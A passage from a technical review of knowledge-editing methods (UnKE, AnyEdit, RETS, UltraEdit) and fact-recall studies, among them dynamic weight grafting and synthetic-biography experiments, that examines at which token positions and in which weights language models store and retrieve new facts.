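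$$h_n^* = h_n + \arg\min_{\delta}\left(-\log P_{h_n + \delta}(a \mid q)\right)$$

Here $h_n$ is the original state at the last of the question's $n$ tokens. UnKE then trains layer 7, including its attention weights, to produce $h_n^*$. For a single edit, the loss is

$$\sum_{i}\|\hat{h}_{t,i} - h_{t,i}\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\|\hat{h}_{j} - h_{j}\|^2 + \|\hat{h}_n - h_n^*\|^2$$

where a hat marks the layer's output after the update. The first sum covers tokens from unrelated text and protects the model's other knowledge. The second covers the rest of the question, including any name in it, and penalises every change to those hidden states. If training succeeds, the entity's representation in the edited question stays as it was, so UnKE is designed to work without entity-attached storage.

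The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with one passage edited at a time. ROUGE-L measures how much of the word sequence in the output matches the target passage. The last column scores answers to short questions about details. For a passage about the politician George Rankin, for example, the main question is about his occupation and a detail question is about how long he has been in politics. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices.

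| UnKEBench | ROUGE-L, original question | ROUGE-L, paraphrase | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| Passage in the prompt | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

After UnKE edits, the model reproduced the passages almost word for word but scored only 42.5 on questions about their details. With the passage in the prompt, the model scored 94.6, so the questions were not too hard. The edited model seems to recall much of the text only when asked the question that triggers the whole passage, as one would expect if the text is stored at the end of a prompt. The low scores for ROME and MEMIT are weak evidence about the effect of position, because the model never learned most of the passage from those edits.

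UnKE's ROUGE-L score fell 21 points when ChatGPT reworded the questions, although the paraphrases had to stay close to the originals in meaning. A semantic similarity score fell less, from 99.6 to 93.1, so many of the altered answers kept the gist. When Deng and colleagues edited 64 passages together, ROUGE-L stayed at 99.5 on the original questions but fell to 60.5 on paraphrases. LoRA, which doesn't fix a token position, scored no lower on paraphrases than on the original questions, but it reproduced the passages less exactly.

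On the single facts in KEBench, UnKE scored 94.3% on original questions and 86.4% on paraphrases, higher than ROME and MEMIT, which write the edit at the subject. It preserved less unrelated knowledge than ROME, with 90.4% accuracy versus 96.8% on other facts about the subject, and 68.8% versus 76.8% on facts about the object.

### AnyEdit: one write per chunk

In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that changing one hidden state can't control a long answer, a limit they call an efficacy barrier. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT's success fell as the target text grew longer, and causal tracing showed that disturbing the prompt affected longer outputs less.

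AnyEdit splits the target into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, either by sentence or by a fixed number of tokens. For each chunk, it gives the model the prompt $X$ and all the earlier chunks, then edits the hidden state at the last token before the new chunk begins:

$$h_k' = h_k + \arg\min_{\delta}\left(-\log P_{h_k+\delta}(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})\right)$$

A least-squares update like MEMIT's then writes these states into the weights. Jiang and colleagues justify the split with the chain rule of mutual information, which expresses the dependence between prompt and answer as a sum with one term per chunk. Each write then has to produce only a short piece of text.

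They report an average improvement of 21.5% over strong baselines, on benchmarks that include UnKEBench and a new collection of poetry, code, mathematics and other text up to 458 tokens long. The barrier to producing long text by altering a single state isn't absolute, though, since UnKE reproduces whole paragraphs this way.

The condition in the formula matters more than the average gain for working out where the fact is stored. AnyEdit optimises the second chunk only in contexts where the model has already produced the first. A direct question about a fact in the second chunk doesn't supply that text, so the objective doesn't train the model to answer it. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* found this kind of problem with facts late in a passage.

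### RETS: protecting the subject's other facts

Long answers are one reason to move the write away from the subject. Another is that ROME damages other facts about the edited subject, which is why Liu, Liu and colleagues moved the write in *Relation Also Knows*. In their example, the edit changes Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. GPT-2 XL then outputs Shanghai Shenhua as his club when edited with ROME, but still outputs FC Barcelona when edited with their method, RETS.

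They first used a variant of causal tracing that adds noise to the words expressing the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the relation's last token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.23 percentage points across layers, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. The relation's last token is also the last token of these prompts, so a strong effect there is partly expected.

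In a second, more informative analysis, Liu and colleagues measured an attributes rate at that token, as Geva and colleagues did for subjects, but counted possible answers to the relation, such as languages for "is a native speaker of". The rate rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking feed-forward layers reduced the rate much more than blocking attention. So candidate answers of the right kind build up at the end of the prompt, and Liu and colleagues propose that the model selects the object from among them.

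RETS writes at the relation's last token once this build-up is nearly complete, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of GPT-J or layer 23 of Llama-2. Its update has the same form as ROME's, with one addition:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\left((C + K_pK_p^T)^{-1}k_*\right)^T$$

The columns of $K_p$ are keys from the same position in prompts about many different subjects. Adding $K_pK_p^T$ to the covariance reduces the weight of directions these prompts share, so the edit depends more on what distinguishes Messi from other people.

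The scores below are for CounterFact and use the ROME paper's lenient criterion. Every method in the table succeeded on at least 98% of the edited prompts.

| Model and method | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbouring subjects (%) | Other relations of the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL: ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL: RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL: RETS without the addition | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
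| GPT-J: ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J: RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-J: RETS without the addition | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| Llama-2: ROME | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama-2: RETS | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Without the addition, RETS is close to ROME moved to the end of the prompt and to a later layer. It does much less damage to the subject's other facts but more to answers about neighbouring subjects, and it works less often on paraphrases. This is the trade-off expected from the enrichment and recall pathways. The change of layer doesn't seem to explain it, because Liu and colleagues also tried ROME at many layers of the subject's last token and none gave as balanced a result, although that test used only 50 prompts.

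The extended version, *Relation Also Knows* (2024), reports similarities between keys that help explain the exchange. At the relation's last token, the average cosine similarity to the edited prompt was 0.54 for prompts about neighbouring subjects and 0.39 for paraphrases about the edited subject. The edited prompt's key is therefore closer to that of the same sentence about a different subject than to that of a different sentence about the same subject. These are ordinary cosine similarities, though, not whitened ones.

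The added term lowered a fluency score for generated text in GPT-2 XL from 626.1 to 577.4. RETS also edits only one fact at a time, so it is unclear whether the balance would hold across many edits.

### When the gradient decides

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the hidden state and the gradient at the position of the correct answer, without locating the subject. It normalises both with running statistics from all the edits so far, then calculates the weight change in one least-squares step. This makes the method fast enough for two million edits.

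In a short discussion of how gradient-based localisation can fail, they remark that gradients concentrate on functional tokens, such as punctuation, or on the last token, and much less on the subject. They give no measurements, so this observation still needs testing. It is plausible because the loss acts on the model's prediction at the end of the prompt and can influence weights at the subject's tokens only through attention. Nothing built into a method that follows the gradient favours the subject's tokens, which also matters for ordinary fine-tuning.

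After about 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 35.5% to 73.5% on paraphrases, but only from 26.4% to 35.6% on multi-hop questions. The smaller gain on multi-hop questions is consistent with edited facts becoming available too late for a second lookup, though these questions also require other knowledge that the model may lack.

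Whether UltraEdit outperforms AlphaEdit, which writes at the subject, depends on the scoring method. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to the same model, UltraEdit scored 87.4% on paraphrases by exact match and AlphaEdit scored 67.9%. When another language model judged the generated answers, a measure closer to ordinary use, AlphaEdit scored 56.4% and UltraEdit 49.8%.

### Position or objective?

The KEBench scores for ROME and UnKE separate the two influences better than either position test alone. Both editors can write at the question's last token in layer 7, yet ROME scored 44.1% on original questions and 23.6% on paraphrases, while UnKE scored 94.3% and 86.4%. Neither the position nor the early layer can therefore explain why ROME's edits failed so often.

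ROME adds a single correction to one matrix, while UnKE trains a layer, including its attention weights, until its output at the last token matches the target and its outputs elsewhere stay the same. Training the attention weights explains only part of UnKE's success. On UnKEBench, training the feed-forward part alone lowered the semantic similarity score from 99.6 to 95.4 on original questions and from 93.1 to 87.9 on paraphrases. Removing the training term that keeps outputs at the other question tokens unchanged lowered the scores to 21.2 and 26.3.

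The position of the edit has a clearer effect on which other answers change. It determines what the key contains, and so whether the edit spreads to other facts about Messi or to the same fact about other players. The objective can limit that spread. In GPT-2 XL, the extra term in RETS raises the score for neighbouring subjects from 35.1% to 68.6%.

The evidence is less clear on whether the model can use the new fact to answer questions that follow from it. KnowEdit, a collection of editing benchmarks, includes a portability score that combines such questions with aliases. UnKE scored 73.2 and ROME 55.9 on invented changes to Wikidata facts, but they were nearly level on ZsRE, at 54.5 and 52.6. UnKE's advantage could come from aliases alone, since T-Patcher, which also edits at the end of the prompt, did very well on aliases and very badly on onward composition. However, UnKE writes at a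 much earlier layer than T-Patcher, leaving 25 layers in which the model could use the new fact. Separate scores for aliases and onward composition would be needed to tell which improved.

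## After fine-tuning, at which tokens does the model retrieve a new fact?

Unlike ROME or UnKE, fine-tuning doesn't target a specific token when it writes a new fact. Each weight matrix it changes acts at every token position, so knowing which matrices changed most wouldn't show where in a prompt the model uses the change. The gradients that Gu and colleagues described don't settle this either, because they show only where training pushes, not how the fine-tuned model works.

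Nief and colleagues developed dynamic weight grafting to find the tokens at which a fine-tuned model retrieves a new fact. The method resembles activation patching, but it swaps weights instead of hidden states, because swapping hidden states doesn't clearly show where retrieval happens.

### Why activation patching can't tell the pathways apart

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model about an invented film starring Keanu Reeves and Zendaya. The fine-tuned model correctly completes "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", but the original model does not. If a researcher used activation patching to copy a late-layer hidden state at "with" from the fine-tuned model into the original, the original would probably output "Zendaya".

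That result fits both pathways. Feed-forward layers at "with" may have looked up the co-star, or earlier layers may have added her to the vector at "Reeves" and attention then carried the information to "with". The copied state is the sum of everything the earlier layers added, so the patch shows that the answer is present at "with" but not whether it was looked up there or carried over from "Reeves".

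Copying the state from an earlier layer can disrupt a retrieval that would have happened a few layers later, because it overwrites the vector at "with", which helps determine what attention collects from the name. Knockout experiments, which block or zero a component, have a related drawback because they remove what the component did before fine-tuning along with whatever fine-tuning added.

### How weight grafting works

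Dynamic weight grafting keeps the hidden states and changes the weights that process them. Nief and colleagues run the prompt one token at a time and choose, at each position, whether the model uses its original or fine-tuned weights. Language models normally save the attention keys and values from earlier tokens, so later tokens can read information from earlier ones even when the two positions use different weights.

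For one attention head, leaving out scaling and normalisation, the update at position $n$ is

$$a_n = W_O^{g(n)} \sum_{j \le n} \alpha_{nj}\, W_V^{g(j)} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{nj} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left((W_Q^{g(n)} h_n)^T\, W_K^{g(j)} h_j\right)$$

where $g(j)$ indicates which set of weights position $j$ uses and $h_j$ is the vector there. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how strongly position $n$ attends to position $j$. $W_V$ determines what it reads there, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. (These attention keys and values are separate from the feed-forward keys and values that ROME edits.) The name's own weights therefore determine what it offers to later tokens, while the weights at "with" determine what the model looks for and what it does with the result.

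If the model uses fine-tuned weights only at "Keanu Reeves", the original weights at "with" must extract the co-star from the name's representations. If it uses fine-tuned weights only at "with", the name's representations are the same as before fine-tuning, so the weights at "with" must supply the co-star.

A position graft replaces all the weights at chosen tokens. A component graft replaces only some of the weights, such as those in the feed-forward layers at the last token, and can be limited to part of the model's depth.

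### A thousand films

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four small models: Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers), Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) and GPT-2 XL (48 layers). They used three datasets, each with 1,000 facts about films. The first paired real actors in invented films, and the second used invented actors as well. The third shuffled the casts of real films, so fine-tuning had to overwrite facts the model had already learned.

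Each fact appeared in five article templates and five question templates. The article templates imitate short summaries of a film's release, with its year, genre, setting and box office earnings. The question templates are single sentences such as "A new movie stars" followed by the two names. Training ran for ten epochs (passes through the data).

Each model completed two kinds of prompt. One is worded like a headline, as in "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The other is a question followed by the start of an answer, as in "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves? A: An actor named". Top-5 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most likely next tokens.

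### Results by position

Using the fine-tuned weights at just two places, the first actor's name and the last token, gave nearly the same accuracy as the fully fine-tuned model. The method could have failed if fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations so much that a mixture of old and new weights produced nonsense.

| Where the model uses fine-tuned weights | What a correct answer requires | Result |
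|---|---|---|
| First actor's name only | The name supplies the fact, and the original weights can read it | Enough in some cases; strongest in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | The last position looks up the fact from an unenriched name | Much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Name and last token | Either pathway, or both together | Close to full fine-tuning |
| Everywhere except the last token | The original weights at the last token can read the fact | Fails in most of the models |
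| Everywhere except the name | The model retrieves the fact without an enriched name | Failed in all four Llama 3 examples that the paper prints |
| Everywhere except both | Some other set of tokens is enough | Almost no correct answers |

The last row rules out storage that relies only on other words in the prompt, such as "starred in a movie", but those words may still contribute. Nief and colleagues found signs of an alternative route in Pythia and GPT-2 XL and left it for later work. They suspect that the model can also retrieve the fact at other positions and then pass it to the last token. If so, this route would also need fine-tuned weights at the last token, which the graft in the last row leaves out.

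The difference between models is harder to explain. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models have more expressive attention, which can retrieve a fact even from an unenriched name. They also note that GPT-2 XL's strong enrichment pathway may be due to its larger number of layers. The results can't separate these explanations because the newer models tested are also shallower. Gemma and Llama 3 have 18 and 16 layers, while GPT-2 XL and Pythia have 48 and 32. If depth is the cause, larger versions of the newer models could behave more like GPT-2 XL. The models also differ in training data, normalisation and how they encode token positions.

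### How good is a top-5 answer?

Top-5 accuracy makes the single pathways look more capable than they would be in ordinary use. The paper lists the most likely next tokens for a few sampled prompts. With fine-tuned weights only at Gemma's last token, the correct name is among the top five in four of the five examples but comes first in only one. Another of the four counts as a success even though the model gives "John" a probability of 90% and the right answer, "Uta", less than 1%.

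Several names, including Stephen, Elle and Tyne, recur among the wrong answers in the Gemma examples, although each prompt has a different correct answer. The weights at the last token seem to have learned which names are generally likely in these sentences, and only partly which name goes with which actor. Five examples are too few to establish this, but one would expect it if the weights respond to the form of the prompt as well as to the entity.

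In the Llama 3 examples, every position except the first actor's name uses fine-tuned weights, and the correct name ranks sixth or lower. So even a model with a comparatively strong recall pathway can depend on the tokens of the first actor's name. In the GPT-2 XL examples, every position except that name and the last token uses fine-tuned weights. The most likely continuation is always "her" or "his", and the correct name never has a probability above 0.3%.

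### Can either pathway work alone?

Nief and colleagues conclude that either pathway can be sufficient and that the model needs at least one of them. The claim that either can be sufficient seems to conflict with one of their own results. A graft at every token except the last includes the first actor's name, so it supplies everything the enrichment pathway needs. If enrichment were sufficient, this graft should work, but it fails in most of the models.

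The claim is true if "can" means that one pathway is enough for some models and prompts, but it doesn't describe the four models in general, since most of them also need new weights at the last token. The abstract includes the qualification that some cases require both pathways.

A fine-tuned model could store the fact at the entity's name and still fail when the original weights take over at the last token. Fine-tuning trains the processing of the name and the last token together, so the new information at the name only has to be usable by the new weights at the last token. The original weights may be unable to use it. ROME avoids this problem because it chooses a value that works with the unmodified later layers.

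The last token's new weights may also have learned something more general, for example that an actor's name should follow these prompts. Without that, the original model might have the right co-star available at "Reeves" and still continue with "her" or "the". To separate this effect from recall of the fact, the experiment needs weights trained on the task but not on the fact.

### Separating the task from the fact

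For the recall pathway, Nief and colleagues separated learning the facts from learning the form of the task. They trained a relation model on the facts used in the test, and a task model on sentences of the same form that did not contain those facts. The task model should therefore give the right kind of answer but not the right name.

In the first version of the experiment, the task model learned from many sentences like "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", always with Herzog first. Because of the reversal curse, this doesn't teach a model to answer a prompt that begins with Cage. The relation model had seen both orders. The researchers grafted components from the relation model into the task model at the last token.

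Grafting only the output matrix $W_O$ and the feed-forward layers recovered nearly as much accuracy as grafting all of attention and the feed-forward layers. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the model (about four layers in Llama 3). Grafting the feed-forward layers without $W_O$ reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. These two models have an effective recall pathway, so the result is weaker evidence about GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

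The grafting formula helps explain why the attention weights other than $W_O$ mattered so little. Grafting at the last token changes the query and output matrices used there, but the keys and values of earlier tokens are still computed with those tokens' own matrices. Grafting the weights other than $W_O$ at the last token therefore mainly changes which tokens the model attends to, and the task model already attended to the actor's name in these sentences. Nief and colleagues suggest that the new $W_O$ converts the output of attention into a form that triggers the right lookup in the late feed-forward layers.

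They also split each feed-forward layer into its first matrix, which reads from the residual stream, and its second, which writes to it. Combining either matrix with $W_O$ recovered some accuracy, but good performance required both matrices. ROME therefore differs considerably from fine-tuning here, because it changes only the second matrix, while fine-tuning also changes how the layer forms its keys.

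The results differ from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that knocking out attention harmed recall more than knocking out feed-forward layers. But the two kinds of experiment answer different questions. A knockout removes the attention that the model needs to read the name at all, while a graft leaves that ability in place and tests which weights must change for the model to give a new answer.

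A second, stricter test builds a hybrid from the original model, a relation model, and a task model trained on entirely different entities and relations. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the hybrid takes $W_O$ and the feed-forward layers from the relation model and the remaining attention weights from the task model. At the first actor's name, it takes components only from the task model. None of the weights applied at the name were trained on the fact, so the answer can't come from the name.

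With the task model's attention at both places, the hybrid reached 63% top-5 accuracy in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. This is the best evidence that the recall pathway exists, because an enriched name can't explain these correct answers. These accuracies also show the pathway's limits, especially in Llama 3.

The task model's attention at the name also helped, even though it contained no information about the films. Adding the task model's output matrix improved accuracy further, but its feed-forward layers at the name made little difference. Training on the task may make attention better at combining the parts of a name into a clearer representation of the person, which the late layers can then use to look up the fact. That would be a third possibility between the two pathways, in which the vector at the name changes to help the model retrieve the fact but doesn't contain the fact.

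The same design could test the enrichment pathway by using the relation model's weights at the name and only the task model's weights at the last token. If accuracy recovered, the fact would be available at the name, and the model would need only a general ability to read it at the last token. The hybrids don't cover this case because they always use the relation model's feed-forward layers and $W_O$ at the last token. This test would help explain why the graft everywhere except the last token fails.

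### Familiar actors, gentler training and real articles

Nief and colleagues were surprised to find that the models used the two pathways in much the same way in all three datasets, whether the actors were familiar or invented, and also when the new casts contradicted real ones. One might expect new information to be easier to add to a famous actor's name than to an invented one, because the model already has a rich representation of the famous actor.

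How intensively the model was trained made more difference. Intensive training on narrow data can make a model forget other things, so the researchers also trained with a learning rate ten times lower and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews. The overall pattern remained, but each pathway was weaker on its own. Intensive training on repetitive sentences may therefore explain some of the strength of the single pathways in the main experiments.

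The same weakening appeared with more natural text. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five rewordings of each article by a language model. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the name and the last token again nearly matched full fine-tuning, while using them everywhere else did no better than the original model. Either position alone recovered only part of the effect. The results were weak enough that the researchers also reported top-50 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right name is among the fifty most likely tokens.

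Twenty articles are a small sample, and the original model may have seen some information about the films before their release. The order in which an article mentions its entities may also matter. Still, the results from gentler training and from real articles both suggest that the more the conditions resemble ordinary fine-tuning, the more the model needs the two positions together.

Mixing weights can also cause errors. Some grafts made the model put most of its probability on punctuation or common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues think the mixture leaves the model uncertain, so it predicts tokens that are common in any context. In Gemma, grafting only $W_O$ and the feed-forward layers at the last token worked better than grafting the full layer, which suggests that accuracy doesn't depend only on how much of the fact the graft supplies. A low score can therefore come from incompatible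 weights or from a missing fact. High scores are more reliable because incompatible weights are unlikely to produce the right name by chance.

The model's success with fine-tuned weights at the actor's name shows that the name can supply the new fact in these prompts. The prompts don't compare different names for the same actor, so the result doesn't yet show that an alias could supply the fact too. They also ask for only one fact in one step, so they don't test whether the model retrieves the co-star early enough to use in a second lookup, as questions about the fact's consequences would require. The paper doesn't report error bars.

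### Which weights change and where the model uses them

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studies models as they learn. The researchers trained small models, by default with 8 layers and 44 million weights outside the embeddings, on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. To separate knowledge from memorised sentences, they tested the model on each person with sentence templates it hadn't seen for that person.

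The models first learned which attributes were common overall. Their performance then stalled at the best level possible without knowing anything about individuals, and only later did they learn who had which attribute. The length of the stall was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

During the stall, the models developed the attention patterns they needed for recall, attending more and more to the tokens of the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the stall, and the new model learned without stalling.

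Their explanation is that until attention connects the name to the prediction, the training signal spreads across irrelevant tokens. Fine-tuning normally starts from a model that already has such connections, so the signal can reach the name's tokens from the first step. It also reaches the last token directly. The model can therefore learn through both pathways, which may be why Nief and colleagues found both.

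When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, existing associations in the feed-forward layers deteriorated rapidly. The new facts seem to have competed with old ones for storage in those layers. This agrees with the grafting results of Nief and colleagues, who also traced part of the recall pathway to feed-forward layers.

A feed-forward layer applies the same matrices at the name and at the last token of the prompt, so a changed memory could serve the enrichment pathway, the recall pathway or both. In the standard account, which Zucchet and colleagues adopt, these memories act at the last token of the name. But their models had only 8 layers and learned everything from biographies, so fine-tuning a large pretrained model may change the two pathways in different proportions.

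### Does post-training move facts?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked a similar question about post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into one that follows instructions. They used a form of activation patching to compare Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their post-trained versions.

Each test used a pair of statements that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model judged whether each statement was true. The researchers copied one hidden state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured the shift from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The shift came from the states at the subject, the object and the last token.

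The resulting maps of influential layers and tokens were almost the same before and after post-training. In the Llama family, the correlations between the before and after maps ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. One set contained 55 pairs built from facts in the post-training data, and its correlations were about 0.997 or higher.

The maps are stable, but somewhat less so than these figures suggest. The researchers divided the range of effects into 20 bins and set the lower half to zero before calculating the correlations, which hides differences among weaker effects. On two of the seven sets, the map for the instruction-following Llama model differed from the original by 0.5 in at least one place, on a scale from 0 to 1.

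The study also provides little evidence about new facts. The original model could already recall simple facts about cities and countries, and probably many of the facts in the post-training data, so fine-tuning would not need to create a new retrieval route for them. The study also uses activation patching, so an influential state at the last token may contain a fact retrieved there or one carried over from the subject.

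In a second, more relevant experiment, Du and colleagues copied hidden states between the original and post-trained versions of each model. States from the original almost always worked in the post-trained version, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to preserve the old representations while adding new ones that the original weights can't use.

The same asymmetry could explain why using the fine-tuned weights at every token except the last usually fails in Nief and colleagues' experiments. There too, the original weights process the end of the prompt using information from positions that fine-tuning has changed. Du and colleagues tested familiar facts and swapped single hidden states, so the parallel is only suggestive. Still, it makes it more plausible that some new facts are present at the entity's name but go unused because the later computation can't extract them.

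## Does varied training text attach a fact to the entity's name?

Nief and colleagues trained their models on several wordings of each film fact, and both pathways still appeared. Training on varied wordings therefore doesn't restrict a fact's retrieval to the entity's name, but it may determine whether the name alone is enough to retrieve the fact. The clearest evidence for this comes from small models trained from scratch on invented people, where the researchers control every sentence that mentions a fact.

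### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work city. They chose the attributes at random, except for the work city, which depends on the employer. In the basic version, each person has one biography of six sentences, one per attribute, always in the same order. Each sentence comes from one of about 50 templates. One biography opens with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later lists Meta Platforms as her employer.

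They trained a 12-layer model with 124 million weights on these biographies alone, using each one about 540 times. It learned to predict the attributes in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data had included those people's biographies but no questions about them.

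The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and more than half of its correct answers were birth dates. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies. So a model can recite a text almost perfectly and still fail to answer most simple questions about it, even after training on tens of thousands of similar questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies by writing several versions with different wording, shuffling the sentences, or using the person's full name in every sentence instead of a pronoun. Five reworded biographies per person raised accuracy to 41%. When they also shuffled the sentences in each of the five, accuracy reached 96.6%.

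### Where in the text a fact becomes readable

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used two kinds of probe. The first, position probing, works as follows:

1. Freeze the pretrained model and give it a complete biography.
2. Mark six positions, each just before one of the six attributes first appears.
3. At each position, take the hidden state from the final layer and train a linear classifier to predict each attribute from it, including those that come later. A small trainable change to the token embeddings helps the model adapt to this task.

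If the classifier can predict Anya's employer before the biography has mentioned any attribute, the model must be getting it from her name. If the classifier can predict it only immediately before "Meta Platforms", the model may be relying on the sentences between her name and the employer.

The table shows how often the classifier correctly predicted the first token of the birth city and of the employer at the first marked position, before any attribute had appeared. The last column gives accuracy on the test questions, averaged over all six attributes.

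| Biographies of each person | Birth city readable | Employer readable | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

When the model was trained on one biography per person in a fixed order, the classifier could barely identify the employer until the position just before it, where accuracy jumped to 99.5%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six attributes from the start.

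A fixed order causes trouble because the model is trained to predict each attribute from the text before it. Before predicting the employer, it has read four other attributes. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so those two attributes alone almost always identify one person among 100,000. The model can predict the employer from them without using the name, but a question supplies only the name. The birth date comes first, so the model has to predict it from the name, and it answered 33% of birth date questions correctly, its best result for any attribute.

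Shuffling a single biography doesn't solve this, because each person's facts still appear in only one order. About one in six shuffled biographies mentions the employer first, and in those the first marked position is just before the employer. The classifier would therefore score about 18% even if the model could recall employers only in their original places. The 21.4% in the table is only slightly higher.

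Repeating the full name was nearly as effective as shuffling. With five wordings in a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, the employer was readable at the first position for 98.1% of people, compared with 5.5% when later sentences used pronouns. The work city reached only 58.8%, probably because the model could infer it from the employer, which always came earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found the same dependence in a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*. A model trained on these full-name biographies answered almost perfectly when asked for the employer and then the work city, but much less accurately in the opposite order. So an attribute can become attached to another attribute instead of to the person.

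### What the probes say about the two pathways

Position probing has a weakness, because even the first marked position comes after a phrase such as "was born on", which may help the model retrieve the fact. The second method, query probing, avoids this by giving the model only the person's full name between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier then tries to predict the attributes from the final-layer state at the end token. Across the different sets of biographies, the classifier's accuracy closely followed accuracy on the test questions.

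This is good evidence that varied text makes the name enough to retrieve the fact, but it isn't direct evidence for the enrichment pathway, because the classifier uses the state at the token after the name. As with activation patching, the employer information found there may have been copied from the name's tokens or looked up at the later token. An experiment could help separate these possibilities by using the weights from a model trained on varied biographies at the name's tokens only, as in the weight grafting experiments.

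### Questions and other people's biographies

Mixing questions into the training text also helps, even without varied biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on everyone's biographies and questions about half of the people at the same time, which they call mixed training. With a single fixed-order biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. With more natural biographies written by Llama, it scored 77.7%.

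The model first learned to answer the training questions, and its recall of the same people's biographies then improved. It later learned the other people's biographies, and finally the answers to questions about them. A question contains no personal details except a name, so training on questions forces the model to predict from the name. The order of learning suggests that the model then extended this way of storing facts to people it knew only from biographies. Questions made up 80% of the training text, and a higher share worked better, so this is far from how developers usually train a model.

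Varied text about some people also improved the model's answers about others. The researchers added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original group's biographies stayed the same, with one shuffled biography per person, and the fine-tuning questions covered only celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and in a similar test with biographies written by Llama, from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes could also read the original group's attributes earlier than before.

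The gain was smaller when the original group's biographies had a fixed order and the celebrities' were shuffled. Replacing the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books didn't help the model answer questions about the original group. The model therefore seems to transfer a way of storing facts from a particular kind of text, and this transfer depends on the two groups of text being similar.

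These experiments concern pretraining in small models that had no other knowledge and were trained on each biography hundreds of times. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that has been trained on varied text about many people and can already recall facts from their names. If the celebrity result carries over, such a model should need less variation to attach a new fact to a name. The 9.7% score is therefore a poor estimate of how well fine-tuning on one document would work.

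### One biography in a pretrained model

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a pretrained model. They presented the study, which was not peer reviewed, at a Japanese conference. The data described 10,000 invented people in one biography each, with the facts in a fixed order. Two-stage training used the biographies first and then questions about half of the people, while mixed training used the biographies and questions together. The table gives accuracy on questions about the other half.

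| Attribute, in order of appearance | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Two-stage training worked better here than in the models trained from scratch, which fits the idea that pretraining helps. But this model was also much larger and had a tenth as many people to learn, which may account for some of the improvement. Pythia, an older pretrained model, averaged only 10.5% after two-stage training and 48.9% after mixed training, so pretraining doesn't guarantee good recall from a single biography.

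The decline from birth date to employer also suggests that the pretrained model relied partly on earlier attributes. Blood type breaks the pattern, but the model can often guess it correctly because there are few blood types. The two-stage model still recalled more than 97% of the facts when given the biographies, so forgetting doesn't explain the low scores.

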